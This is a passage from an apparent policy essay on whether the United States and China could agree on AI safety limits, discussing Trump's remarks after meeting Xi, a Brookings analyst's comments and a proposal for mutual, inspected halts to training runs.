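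Trump's remarks after Shenzhen are harder to reconcile with the usual rival-advantage argument. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and repeated that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But if Xi wants moderate safety rules too, the United States can hardly reject such rules at home by arguing that China would never accept them.

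Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. That gives some support to people who want a larger lead before negotiating, though Trump has also used the lead as a reason to refuse limits.

The failure to agree on limits is weak evidence that China would reject them, because Washington has not publicly offered any that would bind both countries. Xi's words about human control are also weak evidence that China would accept limits, since he gave up nothing by saying them. Beijing might demand more chips than Washington would allow, or refuse to let inspectors into its data centers. Washington could test whether China would accept limits, without giving up any of its lead, by offering to stop specified training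 runs once China had stopped its own and admitted inspectors. If Beijing refused, supporters of premise 3 would have much better evidence for it.
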